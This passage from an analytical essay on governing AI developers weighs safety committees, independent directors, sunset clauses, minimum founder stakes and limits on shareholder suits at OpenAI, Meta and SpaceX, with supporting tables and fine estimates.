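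The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may observe meetings of the business's board, but he is not a member of it. OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, were not also directors of the business. If only two are separate, most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board they supervise.

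Very little is known about how the committee has used its powers. Soon after the restructuring, Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee could request delays until OpenAI added safeguards, but he would not say whether it had ever done so. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the government's request, and there is no public evidence that the committee played a part.

These conditions would also be hard to copy at Meta or SpaceX. Neither belongs to a charity, so the attorneys general have no similar power over who controls them, and a legislature would have to create that power.

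### Can independent directors refuse a founder?

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that arrangements like OpenAI's structure or Anthropic's trust can protect the public. Outsiders may have the formal power to say no, but the company depends on the people who control its money, computing power and expertise. If those people threaten to leave, even directors devoted to safety may give in to keep the company alive. OpenAI's board faced this problem when it dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back within days.

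Outsiders may also make worse decisions. Weiss distinguishes conflicts of interest from lack of competence. An independent director has less reason than a founder to ignore a danger, but usually knows less about the model and may not recognise the danger.

Weiss is equally sceptical of caps on investors' profits, which OpenAI used to have. A large technology company may invest in an AI developer mainly for early access to its models, so a cap on its financial return changes little. Capped investors also have less reason to give up money now for a larger gain later, as spending on safety often requires. Unusual structures can also make it harder to attract money and staff. This problem would be smaller if the law required every large developer to use the same structure, because investors and engineers could not avoid it by choosing a rival.

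The objection about leverage applies differently at Meta. The company pays for much of its AI spending from profits, so its directors have less reason to fear investors and more reason to fear the founder. A director who disagrees with a controlling founder can resign but cannot win a shareholder vote against the founder. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Kenneth Chenault had left Facebook's board after disagreeing with Zuckerberg about governance and political content.

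A law could give a safety board more power than Facebook's privacy committee has. It could require the regulator to approve the board's members, as the FTC approves the assessor, and require the developer to send them its test results directly. If the board objected to a release, the founder would have to either wait for the regulator's decision or override the board and notify the regulator.

The duty to notify would help even if the founder usually won, because it makes violations easier to detect. In the example, deterring a founder who has 13% of the equity and a one in three chance of paying takes a fine of about $1.45 billion. If notification raised the chance of paying to 90%, about $540 million would be enough. A founder could still pressure the board not to object, so directors would need secure terms and a penalty for hiding a known danger.

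### Would more votes for other shareholders help?

Another reform is a time-based sunset clause, which removes the founder's extra votes by converting super-voting shares into ordinary ones, usually seven or ten years after a company lists. If Facebook had listed with a ten-year clause, Zuckerberg would have lost his majority in 2022 and would now have about 13.5% of the votes.

The same reform would do less at SpaceX. Musk would still have about 40% of the votes, which would be about half of those cast at a meeting with 80% turnout. SpaceX listed in June 2026, so even a seven-year clause would not take effect until 2033.

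In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) examine how much super-voting shares protect chief executives. They studied venture-backed American companies that listed between 2002 and 2020, matched each dual-class company with two similar companies that had one class of shares, and followed the chief executives until July 2025.

| | Dual-class companies | Matched single-class companies |
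|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 79 | 158 |
| Median tenure of the chief executive after listing | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Chief executive's tenure ended because of a sale or delisting | 16% | 32% |
| Chief executive resigned or was replaced without one | 38% | 39% |
| Average share of votes the chief executive held at listing | 25.6% | 6.7% |

The difference in tenure comes mainly from mergers. When Aran and colleagues excluded them, they found no significant difference in how often chief executives left. Poor shareholder returns also made a departure more likely at both kinds of company. This fits the broader study of American listings from 2000 to 2025 by Adams and Daniel Ferreira, which also found that the boards of the two kinds of company looked much the same, apart from the number of founders on them.

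These results show that a founder with extra votes can often be replaced, but they are weak evidence about Musk and Zuckerberg. Only 11 of the 79 dual-class chief executives had a majority of the votes at listing, and the median wedge was just 2.1 percentage points. Leaving the top job doesn't always end a founder's influence. Of 31 dual-class chief executives who left without a merger, 21 kept another role at the company, usually as chair, and four later returned to the top job.

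The study also provides little support for sunset clauses. Chief executives at dual-class companies with such a clause had a median tenure of 4.3 years, compared with 6.6 years at those without one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Most chief executives at companies with a clause had left long before it took effect, and only 7 of 37 were still in office when it did.

A more serious problem is that other shareholders may not want to punish the founder, because a profitable violation improves their returns. Aran and colleagues estimate that when a company's return falls by 10 percentage points relative to its industry, the chance that its chief executive leaves in the following year rises by about 0.6 percentage points. A fine at the EU's 3% cap would be about 0.4% of Meta's value. If the relationship held for such a small loss, that fine would raise the chance of a departure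 by only 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points, even at a company where shareholders had equal votes.

Giving the other shareholders control would remove the founder's private reasons for a violation. But those shareholders could still approve a violation that earned more than the expected fine, or adjust a manager's pay to encourage it, as in Admati and colleagues' model. This reform therefore works best with larger fines or better detection.

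Sunset clauses could also keep founders away from public markets. Adams and Ferreira warn that founders who cannot separate votes from equity may raise less money from the public. A founder who keeps the company private may have fewer outside shareholders and will publish less about it. Adams and Ferreira also describe theories in which separating votes from equity makes a founder easier to replace, because a better manager can take control by buying fewer shares. That benefit is unlikely at SpaceX, where a Class B share loses its extra votes on almost any sale to an outsider.

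### Making the founder own more of the company

Requiring a founder to hold a minimum equity stake targets the founder's share of each loss instead of the founder's votes. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2018) studied people who control a company with less than 15% of its equity. Like Bebchuk's earlier paper, it warns that the distortion grows quickly as the stake shrinks. At most of the dual-class companies it examined, the controller could fall below 10% of the equity and still have a secure majority of the votes, and at a sizable number, below 5%.

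Facebook nearly allowed this. In 2016 Zuckerberg used his votes to approve a plan that would have let him sell two-thirds of his shares, reducing his stake to about 4%, without losing control. The company dropped the plan in September 2017. The table applies the earlier example to several possible stakes.

| Founder's stake | Where it comes from | Expected fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Lowest stake each of Snap's two founders could hold while keeping joint control | $3.7 billion |
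| 4% | Zuckerberg under the 2016 plan | $1.35 billion |
| 13% | Roughly Zuckerberg's stake today | $485 million |
| 25% | A possible legal minimum | $300 million |
| 42% | Roughly Musk's stake in SpaceX | $219 million |

Few founders could afford to buy enough shares to meet a high minimum stake. Raising Zuckerberg's stake from 13.5% to 25% would cost about $170 billion at the valuation used earlier. A more practical rule is an ownership-based sunset, which removes a founder's extra votes if their stake falls below a set level. A low threshold, such as 10%, would stop Zuckerberg from reviving the 2016 plan but would not change anything now.

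Bebchuk and Kastiel also consider limiting how many votes a share can carry. If the founder's shares have *k* votes each and all others have one, the founder needs more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the equity for a majority. That threshold is 9.1% with ten votes per share and 16.7% with five. At five votes, Zuckerberg would lose his majority but keep about 44% of the votes.

They also suggest extra scrutiny of changes made after listing. In 2016, for example, Meta planned to distribute a new class of non-voting shares to existing shareholders, which would have let Zuckerberg sell his new shares without giving up any votes.

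SpaceX's Class B shareholders have the right to elect five of its eight directors, which could allow a similar separation of control from ownership. Musk owns 93.6% of the Class B shares, and those he sells generally leave the class. If the other holders kept theirs, he could sell about 93% of his Class B shares and, under that rule alone, still choose most of the board. Requiring a minimum stake would therefore mainly protect against a future separation at SpaceX, rather than correct an existing one.

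A minimum stake could also backfire if the founder dislikes the violation. It would not reduce the required fine if the founder's private benefit grows in proportion to wealth.

### Who can sue if the directors fail?

Independent directors are more likely to resist a founder if someone can hold them to account. Even a very small shareholder has traditionally been able to do this through a derivative suit. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he sued over Musk's pay.

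A Texas law of May 2025 makes derivative suits much harder. It lets a listed company set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% of its stock for bringing one, which shareholders can meet alone or as a group. It also presumes that directors acted in good faith and in the company's interest, so a shareholder has to prove fraud, deliberate wrongdoing or a similarly serious breach. Shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records generally cannot get emails or text messages, which are often the best evidence of what directors knew. Companies can also require shareholders to give up a jury trial.

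Tesla, which had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, adopted the full 3% threshold within days. SpaceX also moved its incorporation to Texas that year, and its bylaws restrict shareholder suits too. At the $1.77 trillion valuation that Adams and Ferreira give for its listing, a 3% threshold would require shareholders to hold about $53 billion of stock to sue. Only a few of the world's largest investors could reach that on their own, and they rarely bring such cases.

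Supporters of the Texas law argue that many derivative suits mainly benefit lawyers, who can sue over almost any large decision and settle for a fee. The suit over Facebook's privacy violations took more than seven years to reach trial and then ended in a settlement that insurers paid, so losing such suits may weaken deterrence only modestly. Derivative suits also depend on harm to the company, and a violation that stays profitable after the fine may not harm it.

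The limits remove one of the few ways outsiders can learn what happened inside a founder's company, but they do not prevent a regulator from suing or demanding documents. A regulator would therefore have to enforce any governance mandate for SpaceX, because hardly any shareholder could.
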